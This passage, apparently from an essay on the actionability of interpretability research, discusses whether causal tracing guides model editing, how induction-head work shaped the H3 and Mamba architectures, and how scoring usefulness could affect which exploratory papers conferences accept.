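Meng and colleagues also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where the model stores facts, and chose which layer to edit from the average result. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where edits work, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at the layer usually edited and close to zero at most others. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

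Thinking of the model as having a memory suggested how to edit it, but tracing an individual fact didn't help to choose where to edit. Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always show how best to change its behaviour.

The editing method also had practical limits. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original version makes a model collapse when someone edits many facts one after another, though later versions address this problem.

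Geva and colleagues' work on the lookup store contributed to the editing method, but the method had other sources too, and someone might have developed it without their work. Bau, a co-author of the editing paper, lists that paper as an example of research in the scientific spirit. Orgad and colleagues rate it high on concreteness and validation, so a project can evidently be both driven by curiosity and useful.

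### From induction heads to Mamba

The second line concerns induction heads, which Orgad and colleagues say directly influenced the design of Mamba, a state space model. State space models process text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size summary, called the state, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. They therefore need less computation on long texts. But earlier state space models updated the state by the same rule for every token, so they couldn't selectively retain information.

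*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) partly supports the claim. Gu and Dao say they designed Mamba's selection mechanism from intuitions based on two artificial tasks. The first, named after induction heads, comes from interpretability research. A model that has seen "Harry Potter" once should predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". The second, selective copying, requires a model to remember some tokens and ignore the filler between them. It is a variant of an older memory test for recurrent networks, an earlier kind of model that also reads one token at a time. Adding selection to an older state space layer raised accuracy on selective copying from 18% to 97%.

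Gu and Dao took the exact form of the mechanism from the gates in recurrent networks. In the simplest case, the new state is

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where xₜ is the current input and gₜ, a number between 0 and 1, depends on that input. If gₜ is close to 0, the model ignores the input, and if it is close to 1, the model discards its previous state. Gu and Dao also had to make this calculation fast on real hardware, which had nothing to do with induction heads. Selective copying alone might have led them to the same design, so "directly influencing" is defensible but leaves out a lot.

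A slightly older model, H3, is a clearer example. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) tested state space models on two tasks that interpretability researchers had linked to transformers' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. On the induction-head task, two existing models scored 36% and 7%, while attention scored 100%. Fu and colleagues inferred that the models couldn't recall a token that followed a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer to do both, and it also scored 100%.

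The gain carried over to ordinary web text. H3's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the two earlier models. Mamba then adapted H3's architecture. Potts cites H3 rather than Mamba, which is the safer choice.

In this case, interpretability gave engineers a small test and a reason to think the test mattered. This contribution is modest, but it seems to meet the definition of an action, because Fu and colleagues would probably have designed a different layer without it.

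Researchers first described induction heads in very small transformers, which Google DeepMind advises against using for open-ended exploration. Both lines of research took about a year to produce their first application, so a check for practical uses at the end of the original projects would probably have found none. Google DeepMind would also accept a successful prediction, which is easier for work like this to achieve. Two cases chosen because they succeeded can't show how often exploration leads to applications, but they do suggest that it's worth checking for uses a few years after publication.

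### Does an optional criterion stay optional?

Responding to defenders of curiosity-driven research, Orgad and colleagues say they want to use actionability as a yardstick, not require it of all work. But they also write that interpretability "should be held to a standard of actionability", and reviewers have to account for both statements when they score a paper.

When places are limited, even a bonus for applied papers reduces the chances of exploratory ones. Suppose a conference receives 50 applied and 50 exploratory papers of equal quality and accepts the best 25. Without a bonus, about half of the accepted papers will be exploratory. Now suppose reviewers raise every applied paper's score by half a standard deviation for meeting one more criterion. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 applied papers and 9 exploratory ones will get in. Exploratory work loses nearly a third of its places,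 even though no reviewer has rejected a paper for lacking a use.

Orgad and colleagues could answer that reviewers already undervalue applications, so a bonus would only correct that bias. That may be true, but nobody has measured the bias or how large a bonus would be needed to correct it.

The reviews at the 2025 workshop could provide some evidence about this, but Orgad and colleagues don't report whether the workshop rejected the papers flagged as insufficiently actionable more often than the rest.

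A conference could protect exploratory work by reserving places for it and scoring usefulness only for papers that claim a practical use. The organisers could assess the usefulness of the other papers three years later, when the result can no longer affect acceptance.

### Which uses count?

Even people who want research to be useful disagree about what it should be useful for. Orgad and colleagues count both safety and performance as goals, in a framework centred on human users. They acknowledge that others consider safety the only proper goal and see performance gains as a "dual use" problem, because the same work can also help build more powerful AI. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie warned that interpretability that succeeds for safety could also be useful for capabilities.

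How useful Mamba seems depends on the goal used to judge it. It generates text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Orgad and colleagues count it as a success for interpretability, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly could count it as a harm. Under Google DeepMind's approach, it would get little credit unless it helped the arrival of AGI go well.

The dispute also complicates the argument for curiosity. Another participant in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that curiosity had been a main driver of AI progress, and so of its dangers. If nobody can foresee a discovery's benefits, its harms are unforeseeable too. Potts's own list of subjects once thought irrelevant includes theoretical physics, "until the atomic bomb". The defender of curiosity answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field set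 this aside when it began scaling up deep learning for measurable results. The defender conceded that this reply wasn't fully satisfactory.

Potts advises the field to diversify away from safety, where he sees no success story yet, and to produce more concrete improvements to models. That might persuade sceptics elsewhere in machine learning, but it could also make interpretability more actionable by the broad definition without making AI safer. A survey that counts actionable papers should therefore report safety and performance separately, so that readers who care about only one can still use the results.
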